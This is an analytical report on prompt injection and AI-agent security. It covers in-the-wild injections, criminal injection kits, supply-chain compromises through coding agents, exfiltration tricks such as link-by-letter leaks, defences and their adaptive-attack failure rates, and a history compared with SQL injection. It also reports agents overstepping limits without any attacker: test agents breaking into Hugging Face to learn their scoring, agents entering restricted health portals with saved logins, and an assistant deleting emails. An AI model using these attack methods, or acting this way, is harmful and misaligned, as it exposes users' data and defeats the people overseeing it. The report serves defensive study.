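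The most convincing criminal case is an advertisement that Unit 42 first reported in December 2025. The page offers military glasses with a fake discount and invented customer comments. Its code contains 24 attempts to tell an AI system that the advertisement has already passed review. The attacker used invisible text, encoded text, text in several languages and text that the page assembles only after loading, so that one attempt might work if the others failed. The attacker evidently had a commercial purpose and put some effort into the attack. Unit 42 calls the case the first real-world "bypass" of AI advertisement review, but adds that it knows of no confirmed success against a working review system.

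Other cases are harder to take seriously. One page on Unit 42's list asks the model to print the word "cabbage" five million times, and one on Forcepoint's list asks for a poem about corn. The page on both lists tells an agent to send $5,000 through PayPal. Sewani takes the exact amount and the step-by-step directions as signs of an attack ready for use. But Unit 42 found the same request on a second website, which has the same name as the PayPal account. Using the same name would be careless for a thief, so a joke or an experiment seems at least as likely.

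Sewani may also read too much into a page that asks for an API key. The page tells the model not to reveal "the flag", the usual name for the hidden prize in a hacking puzzle, so it may be part of one. Another injection is labelled "AI funnies". Sewani suggests that the label is cover in case somebody inspects the code, but the injection could also be a joke.

The two companies' conclusions are stronger than these examples support. Both write that attackers are actively weaponising the technique, and both sell products that block such pages. Sewani argues that shared wording across several sites suggests organised tools. Khodayari and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, which is that people copy jokes and tricks from each other without any organisation. They found that 54 templates account for 95% of the injections, and the most common one is only a request for random numbers.

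Repeated copies of one text can also make a technique look more common than it is. Sewani describes hidden text that sends users to a particular website and calls the technique one of the most widely deployed. Khodayari and colleagues found what looks like the same text 1,262 times, all on a single host.

Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compared the Google and Forcepoint reports and noted that neither team had found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. This is useful evidence about the public web, but we can infer little from it about attacks by email.

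### Injection tools for sale

Criminals do seem interested in those other routes. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes tools that generate injections in emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages. They are sold on closed criminal forums, with subscriptions starting at about $150 a month. The research came out in late July 2026, according to *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026).

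The email tool hides its instructions as white text on a white background, and the calendar tool disguises them as a meeting agenda. In Proofpoint's example, the invitation appeared in the victim's calendar before they accepted it. It contained instructions for any assistant that read it to upload data and then delete the instructions. Miggo had shown in January that an invitation could manipulate Gemini, so the idea was already available to the sellers. Proofpoint also found plans to put injections in online advertisements, which would let an attacker reach an agent through a reputable website.

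Some of these products may not work. One PDF tool puts its instructions in a part of the file that an agent might never read, and Proofpoint says it is debatable whether the attack would work. An advertisement also shows only that someone hopes to find buyers. As late as November, Underhill (2026) wrote in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that Proofpoint had not established that criminals were using these attacks widely.

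### Four attacks through the software supply chain

Developers build software from packages that other people publish, and their computers often install updates automatically. An attacker who can publish a new version of a popular package can therefore reach many computers at once. The best-documented compromises involving AI agents happened this way. The agent's role varied, and Cline is the only case in which the agent was probably the attacker's entry point.

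In July 2025, an attacker added hostile code to the public source code of Amazon Q Developer, a coding agent that runs as a VS Code extension. Amazon's release process automatically included the code in version 1.84.0. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) attributes the incident to an access token with excessive permissions.

According to JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025), code added to the extension started the user's own Amazon Q agent and told it to wipe the computer and the user's cloud resources. The code was already running on the user's machine and instructed the agent directly, so the attack did not depend on a model mistaking text on a web page for an instruction.

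The code contained a syntax error and never ran, so AWS found no damage to customers, but the attacker had still compromised Amazon's release process. TechRadar's *Amazon's AI coding agent was hacked* reports nearly one million installs of the extension, but that figure covers all versions, and many of those users may never have received the malicious one.

In August 2025, an attacker published versions of Nx, a tool for managing large software projects, that stole passwords and keys. Socket's *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* traces the attack to a flaw in one of the project's GitHub Actions jobs. The attacker used the flaw to steal the token for publishing Nx on npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages.

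This attacker also used agents as tools. The malware looked for the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q on the victim's computer and had them search the files for secrets, so the attacker didn't have to predict where each developer kept them. It then put what it found in a new public repository in the victim's GitHub account, where other thieves could also find it.

According to DigitPatrox, Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* counted 2,180 exposed GitHub accounts and 7,200 exposed repositories. Not every exposed key led to a further break-in.

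At least one attacker has used these methods. The Hacker News (2026), drawing on Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026), describes a group called UNC6426 that started with a developer's stolen GitHub token. The group used the trust between the victim's GitHub project and its Amazon cloud account to make itself an administrator, and had full control within 72 hours. It copied the company's files and destroyed data in its live systems. This is the clearest measured harm in any of the four cases, though the agents may have contributed little to it, because malware can take a GitHub token from a developer's machine without using a language model to find it.

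**postmark-mcp, 2025.** This package connected agents to an email service through MCP. According to Kodathala, its publisher released 15 clean versions, then added code that secretly copied users' emails to an outsider.

The attack targeted the email passing through the agent. The agent used its tool correctly and had no way to notice that the tool had changed. Invariant Labs had warned of rug pulls that April, but its warning was about changes to a tool's description, which the model reads. The postmark-mcp publisher changed the program itself, so even a model immune to prompt injection would have leaked the emails. Reviewing the package before installing it would have helped only if the user also reviewed every later version. The number of stolen emails is unknown.

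**Cline, February 2026.** *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) is Cline's own account. In December 2025 the company set up Claude to sort incoming bug reports on GitHub. Any GitHub user could submit a report, and Claude could run commands while reading it, so a stranger could put instructions in a report's title and run a program on the machine doing the sorting. Two months earlier, Aonan Guan had told Anthropic about nearly the same weakness in Anthropic's own review tool.

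The sorting job had few permissions, but it shared a cache, a store of reusable files, with the job that published new versions of Cline overnight. An attacker could fill the cache until GitHub deleted the genuine files, then replace them with altered ones. The publishing job would load the altered files and run the attacker's code, giving that code access to the tokens for publishing Cline.

The security researcher Adnan Khan reported all this to Cline on 1 January 2026. Cline did not deal with the report until Khan published it on 9 February, and then removed the faulty job within 30 minutes. It also began replacing its publishing tokens, but deleted the wrong npm token. The page staff used to check their work listed no active tokens, although the exposed one still worked. On 17 February, somebody used that token to publish a new version of Cline.

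Cline is therefore the only one of the four cases in which the attacker probably got in through prompt injection. Rizwan describes what an attacker could have done with the sorting job and says that a third party used the token, but the post-mortem does not show the injection that obtained it.

The unauthorised version was available for about eight hours. Its only change was a script that installed OpenClaw, another AI agent. Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* cites the security firm StepSecurity, which counted roughly 4,000 downloads, and Microsoft, which observed a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day. Download counts give only a rough upper limit on the number of victims, since one developer may download a package several times and automatic systems download packages too. The same caution applies to the roughly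 47,000 downloads in three hours that Kodathala reports for backdoored versions of LiteLLM, a library for connecting programs to language models.

### What OpenClaw shows about exposure

OpenClaw, the software installed in the Cline incident, is an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own machines and instruct through chat apps. It can read mail and files, run commands and keep notes between sessions. A typical installation has all three parts of the lethal trifecta. OpenClaw is a legitimate project, but few companies would want it on a developer's computer unless someone had decided to install it. Rizwan nevertheless calls the incident low in impact because OpenClaw is legitimate and "does not pose a security risk."

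It became very popular in early 2026, and researchers soon began publishing alarming counts. Three of these are easy to confuse.

Censys found more than 21,000 OpenClaw installations reachable from the internet at the end of January. OpenClaw's control panel should normally accept connections only from the computer it runs on, but some users open it up so that they can reach it from elsewhere. Censys counted machines that answered its scan, some of which would still have required a password, and the count doesn't show that anybody broke in. It also leaves out installations behind a home router, though a hostile email can reach those just as well.

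OpenClaw users can extend the assistant with "skills", which are folders of written instructions, sometimes with programs attached. Many people share them on a marketplace called ClawHub. In early February, the security firm Koi examined 2,857 skills there and judged 341 of them malicious, nearly all from what looked like one campaign. Many included instructions for the user to first install supposedly necessary software that actually stole passwords. Johann Rehberger had used much the same trick on Claude in 2024, with a page that offered a support tool. Koi counted marketplace listings, not installations, so its figure doesn't show how many people were harmed.

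Snyk, another security firm, found that 283 of 3,984 skills, about 7%, would expose passwords or API keys, for example by having the agent pass them through the model in plain text. Most of these skills were badly written rather than hostile. The figure does not show whether any keys were stolen.

All three counts measure exposure, which would make OpenClaw attractive to an attacker. Counting actual victims would require reports from the victims. One well-known loss suffered by an OpenClaw user involved no attacker. Wang and colleagues describe an assistant that shortened its record of a long conversation and lost the user's instruction to suggest deletions without making them. It then deleted more than 200 emails.

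### Harm without an attacker

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, the site for sharing AI models, was a different problem. No outsider had hijacked the agents that broke in, so a defence against prompt injection would have had nothing to detect. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking abilities in an environment that it had meant to isolate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. According to Wang and colleagues, Hugging Face reported that the agents had reached internal datasets and service credentials and moved into several internal clusters of computers. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, read the agents' messages and concluded in August that their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scoring them, rather than stealing the answers. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack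 was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

Agents commonly cause harm without an attacker. Wang and colleagues gathered 253 reports of agent incidents from January 2025 to October 2026 and compared each with the most detailed source they could find. They corrected 76 of the reports and found two that the sources contradicted. In one, a headline blamed an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error.

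After further checks, 199 incidents remained. Of these, 89 were attacks that researchers had demonstrated on real products, 72 had caused real harm, 28 came from companies' own evaluations and 10 were attack campaigns described in threat reports. Prompt injection accounted for 76 of the 89 demonstrations but only 2 of the 72 cases of real harm. In 62 of the 72, there was no attacker. In those cases, the agent did what its task seemed to require and missed an ordinary hazard, such as a test that wiped the live database.

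The two cases of prompt injection are probably an undercount. Data loss was the most common harm in the wild, with 32 cases, and an owner notices when an agent deletes a database. Somebody whose assistant sent a contract to a stranger may never find out, and a company that does find out may not disclose it. The catalogue also includes only incidents in which the agent chose the harmful action, so a package that steals data with ordinary code might not qualify. Language models did most of the labelling, though when another model relabelled the 72 cases, it agreed in 66 of them about whether there had been an attacker. Still, only a very large number of hidden cases would reverse the pattern.

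The catalogue lists 63 incidents for all of 2025 and 136 for the first ten months of 2026. Most of the increase came from incidents without an attacker, which rose from 13 to 77. Incidents with an attacker, including researchers' demonstrations, rose from 50 to 59.

According to Wang and colleagues, Australia's government began an investigation in September 2026 because one of OpenAI's agents had got into its health portals, including one for Medicare statistics. The researchers simulated the incident, giving agents a browser with a saved login to a restricted part of the portal. Agents built on five current models used the login to enter that part in 14 of 15 sessions, without any hostile text instructing them to.

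### Do attackers still prefer phishing and stolen passwords?

Kodathala cites a survey in which 88% of organisations had experienced a "confirmed or suspected" agent security incident in the previous year. The figure appears to come from Gravitee, a company that sells software for managing agents. It is better evidence that organisations are worried about attacks than that attacks are routine. It is almost impossible to interpret because it includes suspected incidents, and anybody who has seen an agent behave oddly may suspect one. It also doesn't separate attacks from accidents, and Wang and colleagues' results suggest that accidents would outnumber attacks.

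Proofpoint takes nearly the opposite view. It speculates that criminals have not shifted to attacking agents on a large scale because attacking people still works so well. The reasoning makes sense. A phishing email succeeds if one person in a large company types a password into a fake page, and criminals have practised the method for decades. A prompt injection works only if the victim uses a particular assistant with the right permissions, and the vendor may soon block it. Google makes a similar argument about the past, when injections were exotic and compromised AI systems often failed to carry out the attacker's orders.

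Google expects this to change as agents become more capable and attackers use their own agents to cut costs. The tools on sale for $150 a month would lower those costs further if they work. Agents are also becoming better targets because people keep giving them more access. Few victims have been confirmed so far, but attackers have held back for practical reasons that could disappear quickly.

Attackers have used stolen credentials and agents together, and even an attacker who prefers stolen credentials may find an agent the easiest place to get them. The Amazon Q attacker used a token to reach an agent. The Nx attacker used a stolen token to reach thousands of developers, then used the developers' own agents to look for more tokens. At Cline, the attacker probably got a token through an agent that read bug reports.

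## Have defences kept up with the attacks?

Defences have partly kept up. The newest models, unlike those of 2024, resist most of the prompt injections that testers try on them. But nobody has shown that a filter or a training method will hold against a determined attacker who adapts to it. Since 2025, researchers and vendors have therefore put more effort into limiting what an agent can do once an injection has worked. Those limits are more dependable, but they make agents less useful.

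### Filters and training

A classifier like the one in Copilot scores how closely incoming text resembles an attack. Its developers choose the score at which it blocks text, so they must weigh missed attacks against ordinary emails blocked by mistake.

Developers can also train the agent's own model on tasks in which a document or a tool's output contains an injection, and reward it for carrying on with what the user wanted. Two simpler methods require no training: putting markers around outside text, or repeating the user's request after it, so the model is less likely to lose track of its task.

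David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) sees all of these as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none. He still thinks some are worth using, because marking the data makes an injection harder. He is warier of filters that block known phrases, and he tells buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

### Twelve defences, tested again

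Developers of these defences usually tested them against a fixed list of old attacks, or with a general-purpose attack program given little computing power. A real attacker whose first attempt fails will change it and try again. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who could do this. The 14 researchers included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

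In each attack, the attacker proposed a text, tried it on the defended system, scored the result and used the best attempts to write the next ones. Nasr and colleagues ran this loop in four ways. The first used the model's internal workings to calculate which changes of wording would help. The second used a language model trained, through rewards for success, to write attacks. The third used a language model to rewrite the most promising attempts over many generations. The fourth used people, more than 500 of whom took part in an online contest.

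Two of the defences were mainly against jailbreaks. These are some of the results for prompt injection:

| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text to keep the model on the user's task | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| PIGuard | Filters text with a classifier | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

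MetaSecAlign reported an attack success rate of 2% on a standard set of fixed attacks. PIGuard was the most resistant of four filters, and the other three let through more than 90% of attacks. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request and, if the agent takes the same action, concludes that the action came from outside text. Attackers who knew this wrote injections that did nothing during the second run.

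On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human contestants collectively succeeded every time. Many of the winning texts, like the email in EchoLeak, read like routine office instructions.

These percentages are higher than most attackers would achieve, because the researchers assumed plenty of computing power, and in the filter tests the attacking program could see the filter's confidence score, which a hosted product would normally hide. They tested whether each defence could be broken and did not try to measure the resources a criminal would need. The tests also differed between defences, so the figures can't be used to rank them. Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as one part of a defence because filters stop simple attacks, and most of the injections researchers have found on the public web are simple.

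### Rules that don't depend on the model

David C wants designers to rely more on deterministic safeguards, which are rules in ordinary software that give the same result however persuasive the text is. He likes one that came out of a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista on X. Under that rule, when a model reads text from somebody, its privileges drop to that person's level. An assistant reading a stranger's email would have only the tools its owner would give a stranger. According to The Record, the rule's author conceded that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

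*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents a more elaborate design called **CaMeL**, which separates the choice of steps from the data those steps handle. If a user asks an assistant to find an address in the accountant's latest email and send her the tax file, the steps are finding the address and sending the file, and the data includes the email, the address and the file.

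1. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program: find the email, extract the address, send the file.
2. A second model reads the email and extracts the address. It has no tools.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps a record of where each piece of data came from.
4. Before each action, the software checks that record against a policy, for example on who may receive private files.

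The program is written before the second model reads the email, so an injection in the email can't add a step. It could still supply a false address, which the policy would have to block. *The Attacker Moves Second* did not test a design of this kind.

Agents completed 77% of the tasks in the AgentDojo test suite with CaMeL, compared with 84% without it. Someone also has to write CaMeL's policies. It suits tasks whose steps are clear from the start, but is a poor fit for requests such as "do everything on the list in this document", where the steps depend on outside text.

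Meta's **Agents Rule of Two**, also from 2025, is a rule of thumb for designers. In any one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- it processes untrusted input
- it can reach sensitive systems or private data
- it can change things or communicate externally.

The rule extends the lethal trifecta to cover damage as well as theft. If a task needs all three properties, a person should supervise the agent, or some other reliable check should approve its actions. This requirement limits automation. An email assistant that reads strangers' messages, has access to the user's private data and sends replies has all three properties, so it can't work unattended under the rule. An agent with only two of the properties can still be harmful. If it reads untrusted text and can change things, it may spoil somebody's work without seeing any private data.

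**Lockdown Mode** applies similar thinking to ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it in February for organisations, and OpenAI began offering it to personal accounts in June. It limits browsing to stored copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live request that an attacker could read. It also turns off Deep Research, agent mode and file downloads, and restricts images in answers. OpenAI intends it for people such as executives and security teams, and says most users don't need it.

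Lockdown Mode would probably have stopped ShadowLeak, which needed Deep Research. It would not have stopped Radware from altering a user's stored medical history, because it doesn't restrict memory. According to OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, injections can still appear in what ChatGPT reads and make its answers wrong. The mode doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and in company workspaces administrators decide which connected apps stay on. Willison thought the design looked very good, mainly because no AI system decides whether to block something. He also pointed out that the mode's existence implies ChatGPT's default settings don't give robust protection against a determined data thief.

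### The loophole in Claude's web-fetch rules

Deterministic rules can have holes too. Claude's web-fetch tool was supposed to open only exact addresses that the user had typed or that Claude's search tool had returned. If Claude followed an injected instruction to add private data to the end of an address, the tool would not open the new address, because neither the user nor the search tool had supplied it.

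Ayush Paul found that the tool also accepted links on pages it had already opened, an exception Willison described in July 2026. Paul built a site with a link for each letter, where each link led to a page with more letters, and gave Claude a plausible reason to spell out who its user was. Claude followed the links and so revealed the user's name, home city and employer to the site. Radware's ZombieAgent had got around OpenAI's rule for ChatGPT in much the same way in 2025.

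Anthropic said it had already found the problem itself, and paid no bounty. It fixed the tool by removing the exception.

A similar oversight affected Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, which could contact only approved domains. In January 2026 PromptArmor noticed that Anthropic's own domain was on the list. An injection could therefore make the agent upload the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account.

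### Replacing the approval prompt

The Rule of Two falls back on human supervision, as did most coding agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports figures that cast doubt on this supervision. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks turned off. Most of the prompts concern safe commands, so approving them is usually right, but the high approval rate suggests that many people have stopped reading the prompts.

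In auto mode, Claude Code has a classifier check each action instead of asking the user to approve it. The classifier is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. A separate check scans incoming web pages and files and warns Claude about anything that looks like an injection. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic made auto mode the default on most individual and team plans from 14 August 2026.

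To compare the two methods, Anthropic paid for a study of 1,053 professional testers doing coding work. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode would have blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

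Keeping the human as a second check would have added very little, because the testers caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed.

The testers were working in an environment set up for the study, and might have taken more care with their own computers. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users had chosen their own mode and a model graded the sessions. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, separately inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it.

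### No successes in 720 attempts

The study with human testers used dangerous commands, which an agent may attempt by mistake. To test prompt injection, Anthropic commissioned a separate evaluation from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, but 42 of 720 (5.83%) succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran in the Codex agent with its own automatic reviewer.

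The result reflects the models' own resistance to attack more than the effect of auto mode. Even with no permission checks, attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop. The OpenAI figures are better evidence that an automatic reviewer helps, because 19.03% of attacks succeeded when Codex ran with full access and no reviewer. OpenAI has since updated its reviewer. The evaluation used Trajectory Labs' own browser connection, so it did not test the safeguards in either company's browser extension.

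These attacks were also not adaptive in the sense used in *The Attacker Moves Second*, although Nicholas Carlini worked on both that study and Anthropic's article. The testers tuned the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not rewrite them when they failed against the newer ones.

A test in which every attack fails can miss a small success rate, which matters because an attacker needs only one success and can keep trying. If each try has a 1% chance of working and the tries are independent, the chance that 100 tries all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%. That leaves the attacker about a 63% chance of at least one success.

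When a test records no successful attacks, the same arithmetic gives an upper limit on the true success rate. The usual limit is the rate at which every attack would fail only 5% of the time. For 720 independent tries, that is about 0.4%. But the 720 tries were ten runs of each of 72 scenarios, and runs of the same scenario are not really independent, since a model that recognises a trick once will probably recognise it again. If only the 72 scenarios count as independent, the limit is about 4%.

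If each try had a 0.4% chance of success, an attacker with 100 independent tries would succeed at least once about a third of the time. At 4%, at least one success would be almost certain. Both percentages are upper limits for attacks like the ones in the test, and the true rate for those attacks may be far lower. A new kind of attack could succeed much more often.

In practice, repeated attempts at an attack are seldom independent. In CAISI's tests, the average success rate rose only from 57% to 80% over 25 attempts. If the attempts had been independent, success would have been almost certain, so the attacks must have kept failing on some tasks. Repeated attempts also leave traces, which is why David C recommends logging failed tool calls. An attacker will probably need several attempts to refine an attack, and a defender may notice the early ones.

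### Willison's reply and Rehberger's attack

Willison accepted that auto mode is better than asking people to click "OK" all day. He was less convinced that it protects against prompt injection, and noted that the classifier had still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic had written that the company should have called its article "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison said he would love to believe that but wanted more independent confirmation. He could not see how any version of auto mode would prevent an attack in which a software package's ordinary-looking setup instructions tell the agent to fetch a second package that steals data.

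Less than three weeks later, Johann Rehberger published a working attack on Claude Code with Opus 5 in auto mode. The attack got the agent to run an attacker's file during what looked like routine work on a downloaded archive. Willison (2026) reports that in a few runs Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command.

Rehberger's success rate of 60% to 80% comes from only five runs of each variant of the attack. According to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, the main version worked in three of its five runs, and two forms of another version worked in three and four of theirs. Three successes in five runs are enough to show that the attack works, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

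This attack doesn't directly contradict the result of zero in 720. A reader of Willison's post pointed out, and Willison agreed, that Claude was misled about what its own command would do and never followed a stranger's instructions. That distinction is important for measuring injection, but the attacker's program still runs on the user's computer. Rehberger recommends running unattended coding agents in a sandbox with restricted network access and keeping login keys and cloud passwords out of it.

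### Attack success rates in 2026

Anthropic publishes prompt injection results in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The Opus 4.6 figures below come from VentureBeat, and those for later models come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. Gray Swan, a security firm, runs a widely used injection test.

| Model | Test | Attack success rate |
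|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Coding, 200 attempts | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, one attempt | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, by the 200th attempt | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 (July 2026) | Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Opus 5 | Browser, 129 scenarios | 0% |

The Opus 4.6 figures are for the model without extra safeguards; with them, 57.1% of attacks in the graphical interface still succeeded within 200 attempts. The success rates of 78.6% and zero, five months apart, come from different tests, so they don't show how far success fell. The two Gray Swan figures are comparable, and they show attacks succeeding less than half as often. Anthropic says Opus 5's largest safety gain as an agent is in resisting prompt injection during coding, computer use and browsing.

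Progress seems to have continued. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test it includes. In October the company released Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model for quick, repetitive work. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's frontier models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. On the Gray Swan test it was weaker than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, mostly when it operated a computer through the screen. Graphical interfaces were also the weak point for Opus 4.6.

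### Can anyone fix it?

The laboratories' results don't refute David C's view that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, because they measure how often attacks succeed, and a complete fix would have to guarantee that none do. No laboratory offers that guarantee for a language model, and OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved.

But defences can still help a great deal if few enough attacks succeed. Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email his OpenClaw assistant, which ran on Opus 4.6, and try to make it reveal a secret. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and none succeeded. Willison, who has often written that "99% is a failing grade" in security, took this as a sign that the laboratories' training is working. He still advised against using an agent anywhere that an injection could do irreversible damage, since a more skilled attacker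 might get through.

Progress in the best models also doesn't reach every product. In July 2026 Håkon Måløy showed that hidden instructions in a Word document could make Microsoft's Copilot copy them into new documents, which could spread them in the same way. Microsoft had had 144 days to work on the problem, but according to Willison no mitigation yet covered the whole class of attack.

David C fears that companies adding language models to most of their software will repeat the history of SQL injection. Those attacks peaked around 2010, after databases had become a core part of many unprotected websites, and it took a decade of break-ins to bring about safer defaults. He suggests that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model. Anthropic is confident in auto mode but still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when it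 makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

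## What does the pace of change say about the field?

Most websites weren't safe from SQL injection until well over a decade after it was first publicly described. Researchers and companies want to deal with prompt injection faster. The time between milestones is one rough measure of their progress.

| Milestone | Date | Months since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| Greshake and colleagues describe indirect prompt injection | February 2023 | – |
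| Researchers demonstrate attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot and Slack AI | August 2024 | 18 |
| Microsoft publishes a CVE number for EchoLeak | June 2025 | 10 |
| OWASP releases its list for agents | December 2025 | 6 |
| Google reports on its scan of the public web | April 2026 | 4 |

The apparent steady acceleration, with gaps falling from 18 months to four, depends on which events are listed and how they are dated. If the list starts with Preamble's private report to OpenAI in May 2022, the gaps are 9, 18, 10, 6 and 4 months. If it dates EchoLeak from January 2025, when Aim found it, they are 18, 5, 11 and 4 months.

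Researchers kept finding leaks during the 18-month gap. Johann Rehberger reported data leaks through images in Bing Chat and Bard, and Greshake and PromptArmor found one in Writer.com. August 2024 stands out partly because Michael Bargury spoke at Black Hat that month. EchoLeak got its CVE number under a Microsoft policy that was only a year old.

A bigger problem is that the five events are a paper, two demonstrations, an official record, a list and a survey, so the gaps between them don't measure the rate of any one thing. None is a defence or a theft by a real attacker. The order of events over the 38 months is more informative. Researchers described the flaw and used it to break commercial products before a vendor recorded it as critical, before practitioners agreed on categories for agents, and before Google looked for real attacks.

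### How long SQL injection took

*NT Web Technology Vulnerabilities*, published in the hacker magazine Phrack on Christmas Day 1998, showed how a visitor to a website could add commands to a database query. Jeff Forristal wrote it under the alias rain.forest.puppy (1998), and eSecurity Planet's *How Was SQL Injection Discovered?* (2013) credits him with the first public discussion of the flaw, SQL injection. A fellow researcher had already told Microsoft, which replied that this was not a problem. Some 25 years later, Slack and Google gave similar answers about their agents.

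| | SQL injection | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| First public description | December 1998 | September 2022 |
| First relevant OWASP list | January 2003, after 4 years | 2023, after about a year |
| Dependable fix in a popular product | June 2004, after 5½ years | None |
| Mass exploitation | 2008–2009, after about 10 years | None known |

The second row makes the people working on prompt injection look better than they should. OWASP had no such list until *OWASP Identifies Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Vulnerabilities* (Williams, 2003) announced the first one. According to SecurityWeek, that list began with "unvalidated parameters", a broad entry about trusting whatever a visitor sends, and only later editions put injection first. By 2023 OWASP was well known and could add a list for language models quickly.

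The comparison between prompt injection and SQL injection fails when it comes to the fix. The remedy for SQL injection was public from the first day, because Forristal's article advised developers to pass a visitor's input to the database as parameters. CISA and the FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024) dates prepared statements, which make this practice routine, to a 2004 release of the database MySQL. Simon Willison hoped for an equivalent when he named prompt injection, but nobody has found one. Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had once suggested that prompt injection might be the SQL injection of the future. Two years after that suggestion, David C called the comparison dangerous because it encourages people to expect the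 same kind of fix.

A dependable fix also failed to eliminate SQL injection. David C writes that it is now rare in websites, but CISA and the FBI still called it a persistent defect in commercial software in 2024, twenty years after MySQL's release. Attackers had just used it against a file-transfer program, affecting thousands of organisations.

The comparison with SQL injection is most useful for the timing of attacks. Prompt injection has been public for a little over four years. SQL injection had been public for that long in early 2003, five years before mass attacks began. Tom Cross of IBM's X-Force research team told eWeek that his team saw 5,000 SQL injection events a day in May 2008 and 600,000 a day in the summer of 2009. According to eWeek's *An Unpleasant Anniversary* (2009), criminals had only recently worked out how to use automated tools to make money from the flaw on a large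 scale. The small number of confirmed victims today is therefore weak evidence that agents are safe.

The wait could be shorter this time, because companies are adding agents to their products quickly and attackers can use agents to automate their own work. But a few vendors run many of the most popular agents and can fix them for everybody at once, whereas thousands of separate organisations each had to fix SQL injection flaws in the websites they had written.

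### Who finds the flaws, and what they gain

Independent researchers such as Rehberger, Willison and Aonan Guan did much of the early work and still do a lot of it. They can publish findings that a vendor would prefer to play down, but they have few resources and the work pays poorly. Rehberger prepared his month of bug reports over many weekends and evenings, and Anthropic paid Guan $100 for a flaw it rated critical.

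Security companies, many of them start-ups, found most of the famous flaws. Aim, for example, had the resources to spend about three months on Copilot. These companies also sell protection, so they benefit when a flaw sounds alarming. That doesn't make their demonstrations wrong, and vendors usually confirmed the flaws by fixing them.

The vendors' own teams can see logs and run tests that outsiders can't, but they also choose what to publish and when. Anthropic released its study of human approval, which suggested that people do it poorly, while making the automatic replacement the default. University researchers have produced many of the test suites and most of the careful measurements, but the models they test are often out of date within a year. Non-profits contribute too, including the AI Now Institute, whose *Exploit Brief* (2026) describes the attack on agents that check other people's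 code.

Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* (2026) describes an attack on Claude Code by 0DIN, a research network run by Mozilla. The attack used a published project that contained no malicious code. A package in the project failed on first use and told the user to run a setup command, which fetched the attacker's instructions from the internet. The agent treated the failure as an ordinary error and ran the command to fix it. About six weeks later, Willison raised a similar attack when he questioned how well Claude Code's auto mode protects against prompt injection.

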